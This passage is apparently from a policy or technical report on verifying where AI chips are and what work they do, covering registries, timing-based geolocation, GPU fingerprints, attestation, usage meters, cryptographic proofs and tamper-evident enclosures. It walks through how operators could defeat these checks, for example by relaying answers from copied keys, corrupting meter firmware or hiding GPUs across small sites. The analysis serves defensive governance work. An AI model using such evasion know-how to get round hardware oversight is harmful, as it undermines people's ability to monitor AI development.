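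In another method, neighbouring systems keep contacting each other, so that the others detect if one leaves. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, who co-founded the security company Caspia, describes it in Semiconductor Engineering. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. But the method does not establish where the group is, and several of the indictments describe smugglers who moved dozens of servers at a time.

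A registry also depends on people reporting transfers honestly. In the Thai case, the registry would have listed the Thai company as the owner because that company's name was on the order. The registry would still have helped, because the false entry would have created an obligation to answer challenges from Thailand.

That obligation cannot start until somebody installs the chips. Avellar notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A registry could therefore give each shipment a deadline. For example, if servers that left Los Angeles on 1 March had to reply from Malaysia by 30 April, a missing reply would prompt an investigation on 1 May. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly left within a few weeks, so a 60-day deadline would have come too late to stop those shipments but perhaps in time to stop the next order.

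When a GPU fails or its owner scraps it, the registry should also mark its identity as dead and reject any later signature from it. Otherwise someone could reuse Bron's discarded identifiers in another machine, or an owner could report a working GPU as scrapped and sell it. An inspector could require the owner to hand over the scrapped chip.

### One identity in two places

If a key exists in two places and both holders use it, the registry can reveal the copy. Suppose landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt, about 10,000 km apart, challenge the same GPU at the same moment. The reply to Kuala Lumpur takes 12 ms, so the signer is within 1,800 km of it, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply to Frankfurt takes 10 ms, which puts the signer within 1,500 km. No point on Earth is within both distances, so two devices must hold the key. In general, the replies expose a copy whenever

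r₁ + r₂ < D,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two maximum distances and D is the distance between the landmarks.

The challenges do not have to be simultaneous. In this example, a single GPU would have to travel at least 10,000 − 3,300 = 6,700 km between replies, which would take an airliner more than seven hours at 900 km an hour. Two replies within seven hours would therefore expose the copy.

The test would catch a thief who copied keys at the factory, since the honest buyers of those chips would be answering challenges at the same time. It would also catch someone who sold the same stolen identity to two smugglers. It would not catch the Malaysian company with its file of 4,096 keys, because the company controls both the server in Kuala Lumpur and the GPUs in Shenzhen, and can let the server answer while keeping the GPUs off the network.

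The company would be exposed if it made a mistake. For example, if a customer used confidential mode on a GPU in Shenzhen, the GPU might contact Nvidia's attestation service, and Nvidia could then compare the request with the registry's records.

A counter would help when two devices with the same key are too close together for timing to tell them apart. Some hardware login keys include a number in each signature that increases every time they sign. If a GPU did the same, a verifier that received two reports with the same number but different nonces would know that two devices were using the key. Nvidia's token does not include such a counter. A counter also would not stop the Malaysian company, which could keep the count on its server.

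When a registry finds two devices using the same identity, its operator still has to work out which one is genuine. Revoking the certificate stops both from attesting, which would punish an honest owner whose key leaked from the factory, so the operator would probably need to send an inspector first.

### Recognition without a stored key

Recognising the chip itself would expose copied keys, because a server elsewhere would have the keys but not the chips. Tee and Happel's method identifies GPUs by their manufacturing differences. Unlike a physical unclonable function, it needs no special circuit and runs on GPUs that companies already own.

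A GPU consists of many streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of small cores that work in parallel. In Tee and Happel's program, one thread in each multiprocessor races to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each thread reads shows its multiprocessor's place in the order. This order varies from GPU to GPU, so the program repeats the race many times and joins the results into a fingerprint. It runs a warm-up routine beforehand and regularly synchronises the GPU to increase the differences between GPUs.

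The verifier supplies a number called a seed so that an owner cannot save one fingerprint and send it back every time. The seed determines which threads compete and how long each one waits before it races, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Before the GPU goes on sale, the maker runs the program with many seeds and records the results. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the reply with the record.

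The comparison adds up the differences between two fingerprints. Suppose the record for GPU A is 3, 7, 1, 9, the record for GPU B is 5, 6, 2, 7, and a new reading is 3, 6, 1, 9. The differences from A add up to 1 and those from B to 5, so the reading most likely came from A.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right GPU in 98.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%). Their program needs no machine learning and no help from Nvidia.

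Each seed works only once, because the owner can save the answer. A registry that challenged a GPU every day for five years would need 1,826 seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed, enrolment would take

1,826 × 8 × 2.9 s ≈ 42,400 s,

or nearly 12 hours per GPU before sale. For 4,096 GPUs that is about 48,000 GPU-hours. Weekly challenges would reduce it to about 1.7 hours per GPU.

The maker would also have to guard the records. Anyone who stole them could look up the right answer to each seed and send it from any computer until the recorded seeds ran out. Because the secret is kept in a database rather than in the chip, a factory employee might control it even though the chip's owner does not.

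### The cost of a slow fingerprint

The fingerprint was meant to replace the signature in a location check, and there its running time is a serious problem. As with signing, any computing time the owner saves can cover signal travel. An owner who finishes a fraction f sooner than the verifier expects can hide an extra distance of

f × T / 2 × v,

where T is the expected computing time and v is the speed of the signal. With T = 2,900 ms, finishing 1% sooner frees 29 ms. In fibre, that hides

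29 / 2 × 200 = 2,900 km.

A speed-up of about 0.9% would offset the round-trip delay between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Owners can speed up a program by raising the GPU's clock speed or rewriting the code, and Tee and Happel name both as threats. They also warn that if the running time varies, an owner could hide the extra delay in that variation. To limit the hidden distance to 100 km, the verifier would have to know the shortest possible running time to within one part in 2,900.

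Using a quick signature to measure distance and a slow fingerprint to confirm identity fails if the key has been copied. The server in Kuala Lumpur would sign the timed nonce, and the GPU in Shenzhen would supply the fingerprint a few seconds later, when responses are no longer timed closely.

Cutting the program into short pieces looks more promising. The verifier would send each seed only after receiving the previous answer, so a distant GPU would pay the full travel time on every exchange. With n pieces, the owner has to spread the saved time over n round trips, and the hidden distance falls to

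f × T × v / (2n).

With 100 pieces and a 1% speed-up, that is 29 km. But each piece would need its own warm-up and collect less of the signal that distinguishes one GPU from another. Tee and Happel did not test this version.

### Stability, scale and simulation

The experiment did not establish whether a GPU's fingerprint stays stable over the chip's life. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to check the effects of transport, restarts and temperature. A chip would be registered in a factory and verified perhaps three years later in a hot data centre in Johor. If its fingerprint drifted, an honest owner's chip would fail verification. The maker could record fingerprints at several temperatures, but that would multiply the hours needed for registration.

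The test also involved only 24 GPUs, which form 276 pairs that the program might confuse. The company's 4,096 GPUs form about 8.4 million such pairs. At 98.5% accuracy, the lower end of the confidence interval for two runs, the program would mismatch about 61 of the 4,096 GPUs in each round of challenges. An owner with thousands of GPUs could also search those in Malaysia for one whose fingerprint resembles a missing GPU's. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of GPUs to need more runs at both registration and verification.

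Simulation is the hardest of these weaknesses to assess. The owner has the GPU, so it can run the program with as many seeds as it likes and use the results to build a model that predicts the answers to new seeds. If the model ran quickly on an ordinary server, the server could impersonate the GPU as well as it can with a copied key. Tee and Happel recommend repeated attempts to break the method, and think Nvidia's knowledge of its own chips would help.

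They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has defeated the known ones could still be caught by a secret one. This seems a good deterrent, but it works only if the maker runs the secret programs on every GPU before selling it and keeps them from anyone at the factory who might help the owner.

### Topology certificates

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) is a proposal for people who rent GPUs online. These customers often cannot get a vendor attestation because the GPU model does not support it or the provider does not offer it. The provider may substitute a cheaper GPU, move the job to another machine or lie about the country where the GPU is located.

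The customer runs a program that measures how long each multiprocessor takes to read from different regions of the GPU's memory. The times form a grid, which reflects how the chip's internal network connects its parts. The program reduces the raw timings to a short summary, and the certificate consists of

H(program), H(settings), H(summary), H(raw data) and details of the device,

where H is a hash function. A verifier can recompute the hashes and the conclusions from the summary without having a GPU.

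The grid is good evidence of a GPU's type. On an H200, the multiprocessors split into two groups of 66, and reads that cross between the groups take 31 clock cycles longer. A B200, which Nvidia builds from two dies, splits into two groups of 74 with a 30-cycle penalty. The older V100 shows no split. To pass a V100 off as an H200, a seller would have to reproduce the H200's pattern of delays as well as its name.

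The timings also stayed steady under load. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, fully busy for six hours and took 358 readings, with a typical variation of 0.09 cycles. A six-hour test of one card cannot show how years of use would affect the timings.

Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in separating two dies, but this is weaker evidence for telling individual chips apart than that figure suggests. One die was an RTX 5090 with 170 multiprocessors and the other an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so a verifier could have distinguished the two products by counting multiprocessors. They acknowledge this and refer to earlier work for GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel's work on 24 H200s is a better test of whether one GPU could replace another of the same kind undetected.

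To check location, Alpay and Alpay timed signals in an early test from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 servers at known places. The tightest limit on the machine's distance from a server was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. They then used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world, to time connections to a rented B200. Of the 169 devices that got a response, they discarded one that reported an impossibly short time. The others placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. A V100 with fewer devices nearby could be placed only within 270 km.

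Alpay and Alpay's measurements do not establish their claim that the fingerprint prevents relays because a proxy in another country could not reproduce the GPU's grid of timings. The RIPE Atlas devices timed replies from a network port on the host machine, while the grid came from the GPU. Hashing the two records together shows that nobody has altered them since, but not that the GPU was in the machine that replied. A server in Malaysia could answer the timed connections while a GPU in Shenzhen produced the grid.

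The grid also contains no seed from the verifier, so an owner who runs the program for a regulator could save a GPU's grid and submit it again after selling the GPU. The missing seed matters less when a customer runs the program, although a dishonest host might still interfere with the results. The method is therefore more useful to a customer who suspects a reseller of swapping GPU models than to an authority that suspects the owner. Alpay and Alpay regard vendor attestation as the stronger tool wherever the hardware offers it.

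## Linking a key to the work a chip did

Suppose the authority's identity and location checks all succeed. It then knows that the 4,096 registered GPUs are in Malaysia and that each key is still inside its own chip. The company also says the GPUs ran only inference last month, but the GPUs' signed reports provide no evidence for or against that.

### What a start-up measurement leaves out

A chip takes its measurements at start-up, so they don't cover the work the CPU sends to the GPU afterwards. That work includes small programs called kernels, the data to process, and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

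Watching one GPU's arithmetic wouldn't show whether it was doing training or inference. Inference runs data through a model. Training does that too, then calculates changes to the weights and applies them. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in a large job, seen in isolation, may appear to be doing nothing else.

An attacker can also take control of approved code after it passes a check. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that fed a GPU kernel more data than it had room for. The excess overwrote the address where the kernel was to continue, so the unmodified kernel jumped to code the attacker chose. Nvidia GPU memory also doesn't mark which areas may hold executable code, so an attacker can write new code into a data area and run it. A Prover could use such a bug in its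 own approved software to run unapproved code without changing any measurement.

### Measuring the model and the code

One remedy is to keep measuring after start-up. Approved software in a confidential virtual machine hashes each program, model or dataset before loading it and adds the result to a running record:

new record = H(old record, H(file)).

The operator can add to this record but can't remove an entry, because that would mean reversing the hash. The CPU includes the record in its quote and signs the quote with its attestation key.

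Petrie and Aarne describe a variant that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on in 2025. The hardware keys of the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a new session key. The session key then signs any code or data the developer loads for training. An auditor who receives the logs and files can check that they match. To keep the model's details private, the software could instead check the workload automatically and use the session key to sign a certificate that it complied.

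A dishonest operator has several ways around this. If it has extracted the CPU's key, as in the TEE.fail attack, it can sign any record it likes. It can also ask the authority to approve a program that is too flexible, such as a research environment that accepts scripts as ordinary input and doesn't measure them. If the authority approves it, the record will look the same whatever the scripts do. Or the operator can run the approved software for a few hours, then reset the GPUs and run something else. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from using other software. As with the attestation reports, separate records from 512 servers wouldn't show whether the servers were working together on one model.

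### Signed usage counters

A counter would at least show how much work a GPU had done. O'Gara and colleagues outline a design in which a counter on the chip tracks clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip signs the reading with its own secret key. The verifier obtains the public key before the measurements begin. It could then send a nonce at the start and end of each month and subtract the first reading from the second.

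An H100 can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days. All 4,096 GPUs could therefore perform at most

4,096 × 2.6 × 10^21 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

which is slightly more than the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". If the month's readings added up to only 2 × 10^24, the authority could rule out a training run of 10^25 on these GPUs that month. It couldn't rule out one-fifth of a run spread over five months. A high total would be much less informative, because a busy inference service also performs many operations.

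The H100 already has counters for its operations and link traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because firmware interfaces can reach them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. He cites estimates that purpose-built meters would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely.

The operator's most obvious way to cheat is to corrupt the meter, for example with altered firmware that signs a low reading with a genuine key. If the counter resets to zero at every restart, the operator could restart the GPU before each reading, so the chip would have to store the count permanently or also sign the number of restarts. The operator could also divide the work among several data centres so no single set of readings looks large.

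Software can try to classify a chip's work from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But those results come from cooperative settings, and he found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues expect that an operator could add irrelevant computation to confuse a classifier.

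### Tracing a program as it runs

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. A verifier starts with a trusted copy of the program and maps the permitted moves from one block of code to the next. While the program runs, measuring software records the moves it makes, and the verifier looks for any not on the map.

WarpGuard, which Lindenmeier and colleagues developed mainly at Nvidia, extends this from CPUs to GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so keeping a separate record for each would be unmanageable. WarpGuard instead writes one 16-byte record for each warp, a group of 32 threads that the GPU executes together and that normally follow the same path. Even so, one benchmark produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 gigabytes. WarpGuard also logs which kernel the CPU launched, where in the CPU's program the launch occurred, and how many threads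 it used. This would reveal someone swapping one approved kernel for another.

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced Guo's attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. The kernel should have added 1 to a value, but the attack diverted it into a function that added 10. The verifier detected the jump because no permitted move led to that function.

On eight inference models, recording only movements between functions reduced throughput by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block reduced it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Even with a 1.9-fold slowdown, the company would need about 7,800 GPUs to do the work of 4,096. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Tracing hardware could reduce it, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent of the tracing features in CPUs.

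No GPU key signs the WarpGuard records. The measuring software sends them over a channel that the operating system authenticates and ties to the verifier's challenge. Lindenmeier and colleagues assume a robot whose owner fears outside attackers, so they trust the operating system, the GPU driver and the measuring software. The company in Malaysia controls all three, so it could fake records of permitted work.

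Running the measuring software inside an approved confidential virtual machine would make this harder, because the CPU's attestation key would then attest to that software. But the records first collect in GPU memory, where the kernel being measured could overwrite them. The prototype identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast hash that doesn't protect against deliberate collisions, so a version for governance would need a cryptographic hash. The prototype also can't cover kernels that AI software generates while running, as PyTorch sometimes does.

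Even a complete, accurate trace would not identify the model. Two sets of weights with the same architecture would normally produce the same trace, so an approved model and a forbidden one could be indistinguishable.

### A separate processor that sees the traffic

Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would observe the work from outside the accelerator's firmware. In their preferred design, it sits on the only route for data and instructions into or out of the accelerator, a position they call an interlock. The verifier then depends less on Nvidia's closed firmware. The processor also encrypts outgoing data for specific recipients, so it can identify which accelerators are working together.

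The processor can spot-check the accelerator by recomputing a random part of its results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on a Blackwell GPU. If it rechecked one operation in 192 at random, an operator who falsified 1,000 operations would escape detection with probability

(191/192)^1,000 ≈ 0.5%.

They also show how such processors could count the operations behind a model trained on many accelerators. Suppose accelerator A performs 5 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 3 more and sends its result back. If each processor kept only a running total, B's would report 8, and A's would add that to its own 5 and get 13, although the true total is 8. So each processor keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed and attaches the list to everything it sends. The recipient adds any entries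 its own list lacks and, where both lists have an entry for the same accelerator, keeps the higher number. A's list then shows 5 for A and 3 for B. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

When a finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor uses its own key to sign a certificate containing the list. An operator could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or had seen its hash several months earlier. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a system halts a run at 10^26 operations and imposes a three-month delay, so reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

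The design includes a sealed enclosure because the operator could also try to physically bypass the guarantee processor. Nobody sells this system yet. A modified network card might be the quickest version to deploy, but it sits between servers, so data that GPUs exchange over NVLink within a server doesn't pass through it.

### Proofs that any machine can produce

Cryptographic proofs of computation, by contrast, don't depend on the hardware at all. The company publishes a commitment to its model (a short value, like a hash, that fixes the weights). For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model gives that answer to that prompt. It expresses the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. The proof system then tests the equations at random points that the company can't predict. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a false calculation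 passes with a probability of about 1 in 2^103, assuming the underlying cryptography is sound. A GPU in Kuala Lumpur, a GPU in Shenzhen and a rented server could all produce a valid proof of the same calculation.

The calculation first has to be exactly reproducible. Ordinary AI arithmetic is not, because its rounding varies with the software and with how the server groups requests. Solberg uses whole-number arithmetic instead. A 32-billion-parameter model converted this way chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A company that wanted to prove its answers this way would therefore have to serve a slightly different model.

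In 2025, Ammann and Dalrymple called such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. Since then, the overhead has fallen sharply for inference. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they check. He also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves inference on a much larger model while keeping the model's weights secret. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a well-known earlier system.

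Training takes much more computation to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proving with a similar restriction. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on text that an auditor chooses, without proving the training steps.

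| Source | Calculation | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg | 4,096 tokens, 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | 1,024 tokens, 401-billion-parameter model | About 9 seconds on one H100, averaged over a batch |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | One inference, 7-billion-parameter model | 388 seconds |
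| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds |
| Xia and colleagues, on VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Score on 512 tokens, 13-billion-parameter model | 131 seconds |

The systems differ in hardware, security level and what they prove, so their times are only roughly comparable. For example, FlashProve by default checks only the token that follows each stretch of text, while Solberg's system checks every token of a reply.

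A company could reduce the computing needed for inference proofs by proving only a sample of its answers. It would commit to all of them, and the authority would then choose 1% at random for the company to prove. At Solberg's rates, the proofs would add 41 to 50% to the company's computing. His proofs suit only openly published models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them.

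Proving a large training run is still impractical. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much compute as the run itself, proving a run that took 4,096 GPUs one month would take the same GPUs about 83 years.

Proof-of-learning checks training with less computing. In Ansari's description, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used in each interval. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each and compares the result with the next saved copy. Checking 1% of the intervals takes about 1% of the original computing. But the verifier needs the weights and data, and it must tolerate small rounding differences, which makes some cheating possible. Xia and colleagues therefore class the guarantee as statistical. The developer's record also doesn't identify the chips, since any suitable machine can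 repeat the steps.

In Shavit's proposal, which Ansari also summarises, firmware on each chip would periodically save and hash the weights. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to explain the hashes with a full training transcript. This links the transcript to particular chips, provided the firmware and the stored hashes are genuine.

Schemes that commit to a calculation without fully proving it take even less computation, and they still give the verifier something to check later. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to inference time for a 13-billion-parameter model.

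### Signing a proof with an attested key

The authority needs to know both that a calculation is correct and that a particular GPU did it. The simplest way to combine the two is for the GPU to use its attestation key to sign a hash of the authority's nonce and a proof that the calculation is correct. The signature shows only that the GPU's key was used on that proof. The proof might have come from another chip, such as one in Shenzhen.

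Approved software in a confidential virtual machine could do better by signing the prompt, the answer and the model's commitment with its session key as soon as the GPU finished the work. The CPU and GPU attestations would authenticate the session key, and any machine could produce the proof later. As long as the TEE is secure, the signature shows which model gave the answer, so the proof adds little.

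The proof becomes valuable if the company has stolen the CPU's key. The company could then attribute work to the wrong GPUs, but it couldn't pass off one model's answer as another's. If it had to commit to every answer before the authority chose a sample, it would also have to compute nearly all of them on hardware somewhere. To hide a month of training on 4,096 GPUs behind a month of declared inference, it would need roughly another 4,096 GPUs to run the inference.

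The company could avoid the expense of proving its work by declaring its GPUs idle. A proof can show that a calculation took place, but it cannot rule out others. To detect undeclared work, the authority would have to compare the proven work with a trustworthy counter or the site's electricity use.

### Chips that never answer

Even that comparison covers only chips the authority knows about. The 2,000 GPUs the company left out of the registry send no reports and don't affect the registered GPUs' replies. At full speed, 2,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 58 days.

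*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) states that the parties to an agreement based on a computing limit must verify all computing above that limit. Other evidence has to show that the list of chips is complete.

**Production and sales records.** Few factories can make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen for sub-14-nanometre processes in 2023, according to Ansari), so counting can start there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspecting chip factories, auditing their inventories and documenting each transfer along the supply chain. The number of missing chips is then

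chips made − chips registered − chips confirmed destroyed.

Small errors in the records matter because the totals are large. If factories had made five million chips and the records were wrong by 0.1%, 5,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing. That is more than the Malaysian company's whole registered fleet. The records also start too late to trace chips that buyers resold or lost track of before the scheme began.

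Large groups of GPUs draw so much power that they are hard to hide from an electricity meter. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the company's 512 declared servers would use about 5 megawatts, and 250 hidden ones would add 2.5. If the hidden servers were at the same site, the meter reading would be too high for the declared servers alone. If they were elsewhere, investigators would have to distinguish a 2.5-megawatt load from those of ordinary industrial users. Investigators also can't tell AI training from climate simulation by electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

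*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check the design of data centres during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts could point inspectors to undeclared sites. Implausible claims about declared sites can also expose a company. The report gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

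Training across many servers requires heavy communication between them, so inspectors could compare a site's network traffic with its declared workload. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine measurements of power, heat and network traffic with continuous on-site checks. Its commentary says that monitoring from outside a building gives some clues, but reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspectors.

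Cloud providers' billing records are another source, since providers already log which accelerators each customer uses and for how long. These records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

Training methods that need little communication weaken several of these checks. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A company could spread 2,000 undeclared GPUs over 50 sites, each with five servers that together draw about 50 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out on an electricity bill or in an infrared image. Production and sales records would still show those GPUs as missing, because the count doesn't depend on where the GPUs are or how they are connected.

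## Protecting the key and detecting tampering

Production records can reveal that a chip is missing, but not that somebody has opened it. The Malaysian company's 4,096 registered GPUs sit in a building it controls, and every check on them assumes that nobody has broken into them. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant if breaking into it costs more than some attackers can afford, tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has attacked it, and tamper-responding if it reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys. They call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the budget and ability to break in, so the same box could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but not against a state.

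### Four levels of physical security

FIPS 140-3, which NIST published in 2019, is the US federal standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. It has four levels of physical security.

| Level | Main physical requirements | If someone opens the device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | An opaque case with seals, coatings or locks | The damage should be visible afterwards |
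| 3 | A strong case with sensors on its covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the keys |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against fault injection | Any breach erases the keys |

Level 2 provides evidence of tampering, and levels 3 and 4 add a response to it. At level 3, nobody should be able to insert a probe through a ventilation hole undetected, which is hard to achieve in a GPU that needs strong airflow.

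The standard assumes that the device's owner wants to protect it. O'Gara and colleagues propose a version for AI hardware with extra requirements for side-channel attacks and high-performance chips. A certificate would still show only that a laboratory had tested the device against a list, and the YubiKey flaw went undetected through about 80 certifications.

### Coprocessors that erase their keys

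IBM sells cards that banks and other companies put in their servers to store keys. A mesh of fine conducting tracks surrounds the card's circuit board, and a battery keeps the tamper sensors running when the server is off. If somebody cuts or drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and the card erases its master key. The card encrypts its other secrets with that key, so erasing it makes them all unreadable.

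In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest physical rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. But in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted the keys from an older IBM card, the 4758, by exploiting a weakness in its software commands, without opening the case.

Neither company publishes much about its physical defences. Petrie and Aarne think this is because secrecy is a common defence in hardware security. Secrecy may suit a bank, but a rival state would have trouble relying on an enclosure whose design it could not examine. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost per device of defeating the best current enclosures, but they think states could probably do it.

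The battery is also a weakness, because if it runs down while the card is in a warehouse, the card loses its keys as if someone had tampered with it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest shipping protected chips with a constant power supply, as is done for refrigerated goods, or fitting them with backup batteries or capacitors.

### An envelope that generates the key

In 2018, Vincent Immler and colleagues presented B-TREPID, an envelope that protects its contents without a battery. It contains a fine mesh of electrodes, and small manufacturing differences give each envelope its own pattern of capacitance (the ability to store electric charge). At start-up, a circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances and derives a key from them. The device needs the key to decrypt its firmware. If somebody has drilled through the envelope, the measurements change, the circuit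 derives the wrong key and the firmware stays encrypted.

The envelope is therefore a physical unclonable function, like the memory cells that some chips use to generate their secrets. Those cells don't protect the rest of the chip, but the envelope's key depends on the whole barrier being intact.

Temperature and age cause errors that the circuit has to correct, as they do in memory cells. But the circuit can't distinguish errors caused by heat from errors caused by a drill, so a design that tolerates more heat also tolerates a larger hole. This trade-off is harder to manage around an accelerator, whose temperature rises and falls with its workload.

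Petrie and Aarne also note that deriving the key may take seconds, while the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds, so the envelope also needs active sensors. Once the key exists, the same circuit can switch to monitoring the mesh, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. Petrie and Aarne add that the key passes through wires and registers, where an attacker with fine probes or a laser might read it. A designer could arrange the device so that reaching those parts would destroy the envelope.

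### Fitting a box around a GPU

Cooling is the most obvious difficulty. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, far more than the smart cards and small controllers studied in most physical security research. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler but would have to let air or liquid through. They suggest a metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a probe, with radio sensors to detect changes in its shape. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its coolant in a closed loop and transfer the heat through its wall to liquid outside.

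Accelerators also break down. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians need access to replace faulty parts, so a company could disguise tampering as a repair.

Larger enclosures are easier to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack, but each one is more likely to contain a fault. Suppose that 5% of accelerators need repair each year. The chance that an enclosure contains at least one of them is

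1 − 0.95^m,

where m is the number of accelerators inside. This is 34% for a server with eight GPUs and about 97.5% for a rack with 72. Manufacturers could install spare GPUs, so that the enclosure could stay shut after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. An attacker who opened a large enclosure would also gain access to many GPUs at once.

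False alarms could be expensive if the response destroys the chip. If each of the company's 4,096 GPUs had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave a false alarm once a century on average, the company would lose about 41 GPUs a year. At $35,000 each, the price in the Los Angeles smuggling case, that is about $1.4 million. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose almost three a day. Erasing only the keys would spare the chips, but somebody would have to give them new identities.

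Petrie and Aarne guess that an enclosure could tolerably add 1 to 2% to a GPU's cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if a company's or government's leadership strongly supported it. For a $35,000 GPU, those increases would be $350 to $700, $1,750, and $7,000, respectively.

### FlexHEG

The most developed design for accelerators is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed a FIPS 140-style mesh that would disable the chip if anyone broke through it. It also proposed protecting the device's clock, since an operator could otherwise turn it back to extend an expired licence. The memo left the security of the assembly chain out of scope.

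The 2025 version by Petrie and Aarne puts the accelerator and its guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. Without the enclosure, an operator could cut the connection between the two and feed the guarantee processor false data. The guarantee processor is still needed because the enclosure can't report on the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne separate the parts so that different parties can make them, which could matter to two states that distrust each other's manufacturers.

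They claim that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what an accelerator has done, but that guaranteeing how it will be used requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the rules.

For verification, suppose the Malaysian company's GPUs are in tamper-evident enclosures and an inspector visits in January and June. If the enclosures are intact in June, the authority can rely on the reports it received between the visits as far as it trusts the design. If some are broken, it can discard those GPUs' reports since January and treat the company as having cheated. The chips don't have to stop anyone from doing anything for this to work.

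This works only if the company can't repair the damage before June. Petrie and Aarne note that somebody could apparently break some Cold War seals without leaving a trace. An attack that reads a key from the chip's electromagnetic field might not damage the enclosure, so the design must also block that field.

The part of the claim about the future is easier to defend. Suppose a state agrees that its accelerators will stop after 10^26 operations, then abandons the agreement. It can open every enclosure in public, and other states will learn nothing new from the broken seals. Erasing the signing keys wouldn't stop it either, because a GPU without an identity can still train a model. The tamper response has to take away something the GPU needs to run.

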